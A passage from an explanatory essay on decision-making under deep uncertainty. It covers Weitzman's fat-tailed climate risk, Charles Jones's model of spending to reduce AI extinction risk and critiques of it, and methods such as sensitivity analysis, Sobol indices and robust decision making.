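Pindyck compared three distributions for warming by 2100, with thin, fairly fat and extremely fat tails. All had a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 2.1°C. The thin-tailed distribution produced the highest willingness to pay to keep warming at or below 3°C. The other two put more probability on very high temperatures, but they also put more between 1°C and 4°C and less between 5°C and 8°C. In Pindyck's model, moderately high temperatures affected willingness to pay more than very high ones because they were much more likely.

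The comparison shows that the shape of the whole distribution matters, but it is weaker evidence that the extreme tail can be ignored. The fattest of the three distributions has no finite mean, so Pindyck had to impose another cut-off, at 50°C, to calculate its mean and standard deviation. The model also assumes that 4°C of warming reduces GDP in 2100 by only 3 per cent. Doubling the assumed effect on growth roughly doubled the willingness to pay, to almost 10 per cent of GDP in the most favourable case.

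### Weitzman's own reading

In the 2009 reply, the infinity was a formal way of saying that the treatment of the tail can outweigh everything else in the analysis. Weitzman never claimed that society should spend an infinite amount. An analyst can remove the infinity by limiting utility, truncating the distribution or choosing a different initial distribution, but the answer will then be sensitive to that choice.

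Four years later, Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, called the theorem an "absurd result" and a cautionary tale. Society would not pay an infinite amount to avoid one ton of carbon dioxide, so something in the model had to be wrong. The tail might not be fat enough, the utility function might not apply near zero, or the worst catastrophes might lie so far in the future that discounting makes them unimportant.

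The paper also has a simpler model with only two outcomes, which shows why Weitzman still thought the tail important. If η is 2, a 1 per cent chance that consumption falls to 1 per cent of its expected level doubles the social cost of carbon. If consumption falls to 0.1 per cent instead, the social cost of carbon is eleven times as high. Both results are finite, but an analyst who ignored the catastrophe would miss most of the social cost in the second case. Weitzman thought the theorem's relevance was an empirical question, but a very hard one to answer because people have so little experience of extreme events.

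### Unstable averages in climate-economy models

David Anthoff and Richard Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for the problem in DICE, PAGE and FUND, the three models that the US government had used. They ran each model 100,000 times and estimated how quickly high values of the social cost of carbon became rarer as the values increased. If the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), α is the tail index. The average is infinite if α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. The example with density 1/x² has a tail index of 1.

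The averages in the table are in dollars per ton of carbon, so they are 3.67 times the values per ton of carbon dioxide. They are for an η of 1 and a ρ, the discount rate on later well-being, of 1 per cent. The last three columns give the tail index for three values of ρ. For PAGE and FUND, Anthoff and Tol gave more weight to damage in poor regions when they estimated the tail index.

| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Index, ρ = 0.1% | Index, ρ = 1% | Index, ρ = 3% |
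|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $70 | $30 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | $100 | $256 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | $16 | $101 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

FUND has the lowest average and the fattest tail. At a ρ of 1 per cent, five of the six estimation methods put its tail index below 1, so its average of $16 may only reflect the choice to stop after 100,000 runs. Without the extra weight on poor regions, the index is almost exactly 1.

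Anthoff and Tol trace the difference between DICE and FUND to how each model handles damage. DICE multiplies consumption by a fraction, which keeps consumption above zero. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, so a large enough loss can use up nearly all of it. PAGE also subtracts damage, but it draws its uncertain inputs from triangular distributions, which have fixed endpoints. Its thin tail therefore results partly from where the modellers put those endpoints, and doesn't show that the climate is safe from extremes.

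With the government's constant discount rates, FUND's tail index is 1.03 at 2.5 per cent, 1.27 at 3 per cent and 3.2 at 5 per cent. Anthoff and Tol concluded that the official rates avoid an infinite average, although one of their other methods put the index below 1 at 2.5 and 3 per cent. Even an index of 1.27 means the variance is infinite, so a hundred times as many draws would reduce the typical error by a factor of only about 2.7 instead of 10.

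In a 2014 paper, Anthoff and Tol had already found signs that average welfare in FUND is finite only because the number of runs is finite. The average did not settle down as they added runs. The carbon tax that maximized average welfare was $120 per ton of carbon, but since that average might not exist, they also considered minimax regret. This means comparing each policy with the best one for each possible outcome, then choosing the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

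Published estimates of the social cost of carbon have a similar problem. Across 2,786 estimates from 148 papers, the tail index was between 1.0 and 1.3, too close to 1 to rule out an infinite average. For estimates with a ρ of 1 per cent, the simple average was $983 per ton of carbon. It fell to $39 when Anthoff and Tol gave more weight to the estimates that each paper's authors preferred. When they also weighted the papers by quality, it rose to $82.

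These tests can't prove that an average is infinite, because any finite set of runs has a finite average and the index extrapolates beyond those runs. But they show that the instability can arise in a model that governments have used, and that it depends on the discount rate and on how the model subtracts damage.

### Which outputs survive a fat tail

An analyst without a reliable average can still report percentiles. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that every percentile of a loss is finite even when its mean is infinite, but that the average of the losses beyond a percentile may be infinite. The table applies this to the loss with density proportional to 1/x².

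| Cap | Chance of a loss above 10 | 99th percentile | Average of the worst 1% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 50 | 70 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 99 | 460 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 100 | 920 | 1,000 |

The median and the chance of a loss above 10 barely depend on the cap, and the 99th percentile is stable once the cap is far above it. But the average, the average of the worst cases and the standard deviation all keep growing as the cap rises. Variance shares also stop being meaningful, because an input can't account for a share of an infinite variance.

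Medians and threshold probabilities also converge quickly. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of a 10 per cent probability is 0.3 percentage points, however fat the tail. Errors in the input distributions still affect them, and the probability of crossing a threshold deep in the tail is as doubtful as the tail itself. Weitzman's 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming is finite and stable, but it comes from a crude reading of 22 studies.

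A threshold probability also leaves out the size of the loss. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that fat-tailed risks have no typical disaster, so a yes-or-no forecast of one is a poor guide. In the example without a cap, one in ten losses above 10 is also above 100, and one in a hundred is above 1,000. A government that knows it has a 10 per cent chance of losing more than $10 billion can decide whether that risk is tolerable, but it can't work out how much to spend on reducing the risk without some judgment about the largest losses.

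## Spending to reduce extinction risk from AI: ten million draws from uniform distributions

Weitzman's infinite averages came from distributions with no upper limit. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) avoided that problem by giving every uncertain input a lowest and a highest value. He wanted to know what share of GDP a society should spend to lower the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. This could happen if somebody uses AI to design a lethal virus, or if people lose control of a system much more intelligent than they are. Neither has happened, so there is no record to estimate from, and Jones used uniform distributions.

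The paper starts by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those infected, and many experts estimate that the risk from AI is at least that high.

### The trade-off

In Jones's model, society spends a share x of its income each year for T years. At the end of that time, everyone either dies or survives. Spending lowers the probability of extinction to

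δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. The speed at which spending works is a = −T ln(1 − ξ), where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would eliminate.

The baseline values are a risk of 1 per cent, half of it removable, a ξ of 0.5 and a period of ten years, so a is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. Spending 10 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, so it halves the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent.

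The benefit depends on the value of the lives saved, and the baseline gives no weight to future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Jones reduces this by a quarter, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, and discounts it at about 1 per cent a year. The result is 180 × 0.75 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 122 years of consumption.

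Society should spend until the last dollar costs as much well-being as it gains. With the utility function that Jones chose (an η of 2, in the notation of the discount-rate formula), this happens when

e^(ax) = aφδ₀v(1 − x)²,

where v is the 122 years. At the baseline values, aφδ₀v is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, so the condition becomes

e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)².

The solution is x = 0.158, or 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Halving the risk halves the 4.23 and lowers the solution to 8.3 per cent. If the 4.23 falls to 1 or below, it isn't worth spending anything.

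| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% |
| 80% of the risk removable | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
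| Future people together count twice as much as the present population | 29.5% |

Spending more isn't always justified when spending is more effective. If it is very effective, a modest amount removes most of the removable risk, so further spending achieves little.

### The simulation

Jones then drew five inputs independently:

| Input | Uniform distribution |
|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 0 to 2% |
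| Removable share, φ | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 5 to 20 |

Jones computed the best share of GDP to spend for each of 10 million draws. He repeated the exercise with some weight on future people, and again with an extinction risk of up to 10 per cent.

| Result | Risk up to 2% | With future people | Risk up to 10% |
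|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best shares | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Draws in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Draws in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Jones's August 2025 slides give the same figures as the March version of the paper. Sampling error is irrelevant here because the standard error of the 8.1 per cent figure is below 0.01 percentage points.

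In most of the draws where optimal spending is zero, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Optimal spending varies widely across the other draws, and in some it exceeds 40 per cent of GDP.

### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

The baseline answer fails a simple check because the recommended policy costs almost four times as much as it gains. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and, according to the paper, lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.33 per cent of 122, or about 0.4 years of consumption.

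The equation seems to include ten years of benefit but only one year of cost. The speed a includes the factor T because ten years of spending reduce the risk more than one year does. But the cost side includes only the well-being lost by giving up consumption in one year, and v is also measured in single years. Counting the cost in all ten years divides the 4.23 by ten, giving 0.42. The first dollar spent then buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best share at the baseline is zero.

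Jones's informal argument does not have this problem. Jones values avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000 per person, slightly more than a year's GDP per person, and spreads that sum over 10 or 20 years to get spending of 5 to 10 per cent of GDP a year. But this is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and the baseline policy removes only a third of it.

With a ten-year period, the correction is easy to apply because it has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The last column below and the published equation's results for 5 and 10 per cent are recalculations that Jones did not publish.

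| Risk without spending | Best share, published equation | Best share, all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The simulation's results change just as much. When the risk is at most 2 per cent, including every year's cost means that spending nothing is best in about 85 per cent of draws instead of 33 per cent. When the risk can be as high as 10 per cent, spending nothing is best in about half of draws with every year's cost included.

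Large spending could still be justified, but the case now depends on the size of the risk. Jones deliberately chose a cautious figure of 1 per cent. In the survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, the medians were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, and the means were above 10 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the corrected equation produces Jones's original result of 15.8 per cent of GDP. Giving future people the weight they have in Jones's altruistic case would also justify some spending at a risk of 1 per cent, but only 2.7 per cent of GDP instead of 29.5.

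Ten million draws could not have exposed the problem, because all of them used the same equation.

### The average of the best choices

A government has to choose one share of GDP to spend before it knows the inputs, rather than a different share for each draw. The best share is not generally the average of the shares it would choose if it knew them.

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, and everything else is at the baseline. Jones's published equation gives a best share to spend of zero in the first case and 23.2 per cent in the second, for an average of 11.6 per cent. But the best single share to choose without knowing which risk is correct is 15.8 per cent, the same as for a known risk of 1 per cent.

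To see why, take the average of the extinction probability across the draws. If the inputs are independent, it is

average of δ(x) = mean of δ₀ × [1 − mean of φ × (1 − mean of e^(−ax))].

The best single choice depends only on the means of the risk, the removable share and the value of a life. For example, it is the same whether the risk is known to be 1 per cent, is uniform between 0 and 2 per cent, or is usually negligible but occasionally very high, as long as the mean is 1 per cent. Drawing these three inputs at random changes the histogram of best shares and its mean, but using only the inputs' means would lead to the same decision.

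Effectiveness is different because it appears inside the exponential. With a ten-year period and the other inputs at their means, replacing a known ξ of 0.5 with Jones's uniform distribution lowers the best single choice of spending from 15.8 to 11.9 per cent of GDP. If spending works well, the first few per cent of GDP remove most of the removable risk, and if it works badly, further spending achieves little, so both possibilities reduce the average return on additional spending. Uncertainty about the length of the period lowers the best choice a little further.

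With all five of Jones's distributions, the best single level of spending in the published equation is about 10.6 per cent of GDP. Jones reports an average of 8.1 per cent, which is lower mainly because the best share rises more slowly as the risk grows. Increasing the risk from zero to 1 per cent adds 15.8 percentage points to the best share, while increasing it from 1 to 2 per cent adds only 7.4.

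When all the years of cost are counted, about 15 per cent of draws favour some spending, so the average of the best shares is above zero. But the best single choice is zero, because on average the first dollar buys only about 49 cents' worth of safety. Some spending becomes the best single choice once the mean risk exceeds about 2 per cent. With Jones's higher ceiling, the mean risk is 5 per cent and the best single choice is about 4 per cent of GDP a year.

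Climate economists had met this problem earlier. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that the policymaker in a simulation of this kind is never uncertain. In each draw the policymaker knows every input, and only the modeller is uncertain. The average is therefore what society would expect to spend if it were going to learn the true inputs just before deciding. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared averages of this kind with the truly optimal policy in a version of DICE. The averages were wrong about the size of uncertainty's effect and could also be wrong about its direction. They were also inconsistent with each other, combining a larger cut in emissions with less spending on it.

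Monte Carlo simulation can still find the right answer with the procedure that Lemoine and Rudik describe. The modeller fixes one policy, runs it through all the draws, records average well-being, and repeats this for other policies until none does better. For Jones's model, this would require little more computing than the original exercise.

### What the uniform distributions assume

Jones chose wide ranges to reflect "a great deal of uncertainty". Those for the removable share and for effectiveness cover nearly everything from useless to perfect, but the range for the risk is narrow. It excludes the survey's medians of 5 and 10 per cent, so a typical researcher in the survey would reject it. A firm sceptic would also reject it, because it implies a 95 per cent probability that the risk is above 0.1 per cent.

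The best single level of spending depends only on the mean risk, so a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 per cent gives the same answer as a fixed risk of 1 per cent. As with the job-creation scheme, the choice of scale matters greatly. If the risk lies between 0.01 and 2 per cent and its logarithm is uniformly distributed, the mean falls to 0.38 per cent. The best single level of spending in the published equation then drops from 10.6 to 3.9 per cent of GDP, although the upper limit is the same and the lower limit has barely moved.

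The inputs for how much spending reduces the risk have even less evidence behind them. Together, their means imply that spending a year's GDP would remove about a quarter of the extinction risk, and nobody has evidence for or against this. In a rough calculation before the simulation, Jones assumed that 1 per cent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its level. At the baseline optimum, the same increase cuts it by 0.275 per cent, more than 27 times that minimum.

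A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had not read Jones's paper but asked how much risk reduction it assumed per dollar. The commenter also observed that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse each other of increasing it. In Jones's distributions, spending never increases the risk, since in every draw it either lowers the risk or does nothing.

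Pindyck's objection to simulating climate damage is therefore stronger here. Climate modellers at least had measurements of the effect of small temperature changes.

### Biased surveys and unknown probabilities

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the New York Federal Reserve, commented on the paper at a conference in July 2025. His *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* calls the paper "admirably bold" and its assumptions transparent, but questions most parts of the calculation.

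The survey's answers may be biased, because people tend to handle small probabilities badly and are influenced by how a question is framed. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey's organisers were looking for alarming answers. One critic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, complained that many questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Jones's simulation seems well protected against this criticism, because its highest risk is less than half the lower of the survey's medians. But once the model includes the full cost, the case for large spending depends on a risk closer to the survey's answers, so any bias in them matters much more.

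Lashkari also asks whether society should maximise average well-being when it doesn't know the probabilities. Many people are ambiguity-averse, meaning that they dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, give the example of two lotteries with the same prize. One has a known 50 per cent chance of winning, and the other has a chance of either 25 or 75 per cent, with equal probability. Someone who maximises average well-being is indifferent between them, while an ambiguity-averse person prefers the first.

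Lashkari models ambiguity aversion with the max-min rule, under which society judges each level of spending by the worst probability it considers possible and chooses the level whose worst case is least bad. In Jones's model, whether this cautious rule calls for more spending on safety depends on which input is unknown.

| What society doesn't know | Worst case | Best share, published equation |
|---|---|---|
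| Only the risk, from 0 to 2% | Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk and the removable share | Risk of 2%, none of it removable | 0 |

In the second case, a society that assumes the worst about its own ability to reduce the risk concludes that spending is pointless.

Less extreme forms of ambiguity aversion work in the same way. Alary and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion raises spending on prevention only if an extra dollar does more good under the less favourable possibilities. This condition holds when the risk is unknown, because a dollar achieves most when the danger is greatest, but fails when the removable share is unknown, because the less favourable possibilities are then those in which a dollar achieves little. Jones's simulation has both kinds of uncertainty, so ambiguity aversion could push the answer either way. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*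 finds plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises spending, but does not show that it always does. As in Jones's model, people in that paper pay for prevention before they learn the outcome.

### Paying for safety and slowing AI down

In Jones's model, income grows at the same rate however much society spends on safety. Lashkari doubts that growth and safety spending can be separated, because most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it. In mid-2025, total investment in AI was about 1 per cent of US GDP. A safety budget of 8 per cent would have been about eight times as large, and it's hard to see how anyone could spend it without changing the industry.

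If the most effective safety measure is to slow AI down, its main cost is lost or delayed growth, which the model leaves out. Jones examined that trade-off in a separate 2024 model, in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. According to Jones's slides, a society with logarithmic utility would accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction for that growth. With the spending model's utility function, the acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent or less, though it is much higher if AI would also cure major diseases.

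*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the risk as a result of competition between companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on the size of the market. More money can therefore increase the risk, a possibility that Jones's range for effectiveness excludes.

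Lashkari's last objection is that Jones's model fixes one spending share for the whole period, whereas society will learn more about the danger as AI develops and can adjust its spending accordingly. It isn't clear whether accounting for this would raise or lower the recommended share. Waiting saves money if the danger turns out to be small, but if it is large, some of the best opportunities to reduce it may have passed.

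### Evidence from asteroids

Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, tested the value of life against what governments actually pay to prevent extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at asteroids, which could also kill everyone and where one country's spending also protects the rest. The US has spent roughly $3 billion, on a generous estimate, to find dangerous asteroids and learn to deflect them. Chevalier guesses that this halved the risk to the US population, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths avoided, so the implied value of a life is

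$3 billion / 4,100 ≈ $0.75 million.

Jones's baseline uses $7.5 million after allowing for the ten-year delay. Reducing this tenfold turns the 4.23 into 0.42, so the best share is zero even in the published equation. Jones's range, $5 million to $15 million before allowing for the delay, is far above that reduced value.

Chevalier's figure is rough and rests on a guess about how much the asteroid programme achieved. It also describes what governments do, which may not be what they should do. Chevalier accepts that Jones's calculation could be right if extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Governments might spend little because the public struggles with tiny probabilities, or because each country hopes another will pay. Relying on others in this way is a serious problem for AI, because a country that restrains its own companies gives up income while other countries share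 the safety, and some of them may respond by taking greater risks.

### Jones's defence

Jones argues that large spending is justified for most combinations of inputs, even for people who care nothing about future generations, and is a waste only when the risk is low and the spending is ineffective. He does not claim to know the right amount. His January 2025 version said that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP "is optimal" in most of the scenarios considered. The March version changed this to "can be justified", and the published chapter's abstract keeps the softer wording. In an interview with Stanford's business school, reported by Gilson (2026), Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

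Jones's result has been cited without its qualifications. In a lecture in May 2026, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh gave more than 8 per cent of GDP as the result of Jones's "baseline selfish calibration" (the text is in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*). The baseline result is 15.8 per cent, and the 8.1 per cent is an average of the best choices in millions of simulated worlds.

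Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is optimal in 65.1 per cent of the draws, but this figure only measures the share of Jones's chosen ranges in which the equation gives that result. It would be the probability that such spending is right only if the uniform distributions described real beliefs and the equation were correct. With the full cost included, optimal spending is zero for most combinations of inputs in the main simulation.

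The argument for spending a smaller sum is better. Jones says in his August slides that a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. In the baseline model, spending $100 billion once would remove only about 0.2 per cent of the removable risk, too little to justify the cost. But the model assumes that each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, while a sensible programme would start with its most promising projects. If the first $100 billion removed 1 per cent of the removable risk, it would lower the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points. For 340 million Americans, whose lives the baseline values at about $6.8 million each after the delay and discounting, that would be worth about $115 billion. Whether the first $100 billion would remove that much risk depends on particular research projects and safeguards, and Jones's simulation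 contains no information about them.

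## Testing whether the distributions decide the answer

Jones's recommended spending depended heavily on the range for extinction risk. Ten million draws did not reveal this because they all used the same range, so an analyst has to test for such dependence deliberately. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum*, adopt the economist Edward Leamer's standard. The analyst tries a set of alternative assumptions broad enough for a critic to take seriously, and trusts the conclusion only if the answers stay close.

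Suppose a government is considering a training programme that costs $3,000 per participant. The benefit is the average yearly rise in earnings times the number of years it lasts. An analyst gives the rise a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $500, gives the duration a mean of four years and a standard deviation of two, and draws the two independently. The average benefit is $4,000, so the average net gain is $1,000 per participant.

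### Replacing one distribution with a rival

The simplest test is to replace one input distribution with another that an informed critic could defend, rerun the simulation and see whether the recommendation changes. The rerun should use the same random numbers for the other inputs, to reduce the effect of sampling error on the comparison.

| Change to the training model | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
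| None | $1,000 |
| Duration has a longer upper tail but the same mean | $1,000 |
| Duration has a mean of 2.5 years | −$500 |
| Larger rises last longer (correlation of 0.5) | $1,500 |
| Larger rises fade sooner (correlation of −0.5) | $500 |

The average result here depends heavily on the mean of the distribution for duration but not on its shape, because the average of a product of independent inputs is the product of their averages. The programme breaks even at a mean of three years, a threshold analysts call a switch point or switching value, so the government should look for evidence on whether the gains last that long.

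The test covers only the alternative distributions that the analyst thinks of, and someone who wants a result to look robust can choose alternatives that barely differ from the original. Testing one distribution at a time can also miss a combination that turns a net benefit into a loss. Lowering only the mean duration to 3.2 years, or only the mean rise to $800, leaves a net benefit of $200, but lowering both produces a loss of $440.

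### Moving one input at a time

Analysts often make a similar mistake when they test which inputs matter. They vary one input at a time and hold the others at their central values. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the central values in the middle. Varying one input at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and this sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 per cent of the space.

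*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and reported that 42 per cent failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly. That figure seems to exclude papers with an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis, since Saltelli and colleagues' 2017 draft reports that the other 58 per cent varied the inputs together. Of all the papers, 34 per cent moved one input at a time, 41 per cent varied them together, and 25 per cent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis.

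Varying one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, so that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one paper in ten. In economics and finance, they found that analysts often ran a full Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the spread of results, but varied one input at a time to find what caused it. The analysts could have got better evidence from the simulation they had already run by plotting its output against each input.

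Saltelli and colleagues attribute the habit to poor statistical training, imitation of well-known papers and reluctance to see the results. Running a model at unusual combinations of inputs tends to crash it or expose bugs. It may also produce a range from large losses to large gains, which the people who commissioned the analysis may not want to see.

### Sobol indices

Variance shares are exact when a model adds up independent inputs. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, extend them to models that multiply inputs or combine them in other ways. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, explain the two main kinds. The first-order index of an input is

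Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the output and Xᵢ is the input. To calculate it, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of Xᵢ. The variance of those averages, divided by the variance of the output, is the fraction of the variance that learning Xᵢ would remove on average.

The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

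To calculate the total index for Xᵢ, the analyst fixes every other input and measures how much of the output's variance remains, averaging over many values of the fixed inputs. The total index includes interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

For a product of two independent inputs with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

Var(Y) = m₂²s₁² + m₁²s₂² + s₁²s₂².

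In the training programme, the rise in earnings contributes 4² × 500², or 4 million, to the variance. Duration contributes 1,000² × 2², also 4 million, and the interaction contributes 500² × 2², or 1 million. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 4/9 (44 per cent) and a total index of 5/9 (56 per cent). The first-order indices add up to 89 per cent because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices add up to 111 per cent because they count it twice.

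An input can matter even if its first-order index is zero. A government's gain from holding foreign currency is its holding times the change in the exchange rate. If both can be positive or negative and average zero, learning only one of them leaves the expected gain at zero. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, although both total indices are 100 per cent.

Anderson and colleagues show that analysts can get this kind of information from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample, without designing new experiments. They also warn that variance is a poor summary of a skewed output, and that it no longer divides cleanly into separate effects and interactions when inputs are correlated. For those cases they add a measure of how much the whole output distribution changes when an input's value becomes known.

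None of these measures can detect a wrong input range. Analysts of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimetre of water a year would seep through the rock. Later evidence suggested about 3,000 millimetres. Saltelli (2011) points out in *Sensitivity auditing* that a sensitivity analysis over the original range would then be useless.

### Comparing policies draw by draw

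A choice between policies can be easy even when the output distributions are wide. Suppose policy A costs X and policy B costs X + 5, in millions of dollars, and X could be anything from 100 to 900. A is cheaper by $5 million in every draw, even though the two ranges, 100 to 900 and 105 to 905, almost coincide and would make the policies look about equally good on a chart.

To see this, the analyst has to use the same draw of X for both policies and record the difference. If the computer drew X separately for each policy from a uniform distribution, A would be cheaper in only 50.6 per cent of runs. The analyst would need about 107,000 such runs to reduce the standard error of the average difference to $1 million, whereas a single paired draw gives the exact difference.

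The distribution of X becomes important if a policy changes how strongly the cost depends on X. Suppose policy C costs 45 + 0.9X. It is cheaper than A whenever X is above 450, which happens in 56 per cent of draws, and it saves $5 million on average. If the mean of X were below 450, A would be cheaper on average.

X also shows why a Sobol index is a poor guide to what a government should study. X accounts for all the variance in the cost of A, but learning its value would not help anyone choose between A and B. Similarly, in the basic-income comparison, the value of an hour's work accounted for most of the basic job's variance but did not affect the published ranking.

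### What better information is worth

The value of perfect information is the average improvement in a decision from learning the truth before making it. Suppose a policy's net benefit follows a normal curve with a mean of $1 billion. Without more information, the government adopts the policy and gains $1 billion on average. With perfect information, it would adopt the policy only if the net benefit were positive, and so would avoid every loss. This is worth

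value = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s),

where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−m/s) is the chance that the policy does harm.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the policy does harm | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 46% | $3.5 billion |
| $2 billion | 31% | $0.4 billion |

The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what research is worth, since real studies leave some uncertainty. It also depends on the assumed distribution. If the analyst who chose a standard deviation of $2 billion was as overconfident as the executives in Ben-David and colleagues' survey, the standard deviation should be about $5.4 billion. The value of perfect information is then $1.7 billion, more than four times the original estimate. Overconfident analysts will therefore tend to recommend too little research.

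The same formula can put a value on learning a single input. If the duration of the training programme's benefits follows a normal curve, learning it before the decision is worth about $400 per participant. For 100,000 participants, this would justify spending up to $40 million on a follow-up study, if the government can wait for the results and the study establishes how long the benefits last.

### Probability bounds

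When the evidence does not support any single distribution, the analyst can calculate probability bounds, which are the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with what is known.

Suppose a construction project's cost overrun will be between 0 and 100 per cent, with an average of 20 per cent. The chance of an overrun of at least 50 per cent can't be more than 20/50, or 40 per cent, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 20. It could be zero if the overrun were certain to be 20 per cent. An analyst who chose a triangular distribution that peaks at zero and ends at 60 per cent would match the average and report a chance of 2.8 per cent, but that figure would come almost entirely from the choice of a triangle.

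Bounds are also useful when nobody knows how two risks are related. If a recession and a banking crisis are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of both is 1 per cent. Without assuming independence, it could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent.

In a larger model, the analyst can run one simulation inside another. On each pass, the outer loop picks a distribution for each input from those the evidence allows, and the inner loop runs an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation with those distributions. The highest and lowest probabilities from all the passes are the bounds, although they may be too narrow because the outer loop can miss the most extreme combinations of distributions.

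Bounds are often too wide to be useful. If the chance of a large overrun is somewhere between 0 and 40 per cent, a ministry that would accept a 50 per cent chance can decide, but one that would accept only 10 per cent cannot. The bounds also depend on assumptions, in this case the average of 20 per cent.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. It searches for the conditions under which a policy fails. The analyst:

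1. Lists the possible policies and defines failure, for example a benefit smaller than the cost.
2. Runs each policy through thousands of combinations of inputs, spread over wide ranges.
3. Looks for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
4. Asks the people making the decision whether those conditions are plausible, and revises the policy to cope with them.

The training programme fails when its benefit is below $3,000. To reach that amount, a yearly rise in earnings of $1,500 has to last two years, a rise of $1,000 three years and a rise of $500 six years. Officials can discuss whether a $1,000 rise is likely to fade within three years without agreeing on a full distribution. They could also change the contract so that the training company receives $1,000 of its $3,000 only if participants still earn more in the third year. The programme would then break even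 if a $1,000 rise vanished after two years.

Like Jones's 65.1 per cent, the share of combinations in which a policy fails depends on the ranges the analyst searched, so it is not a probability. If every policy fails in some combinations, officials still have to judge which failure is more likely. The method may therefore only postpone the argument about probabilities, but it does narrow that argument to a few conditions.

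### Sensitivity auditing

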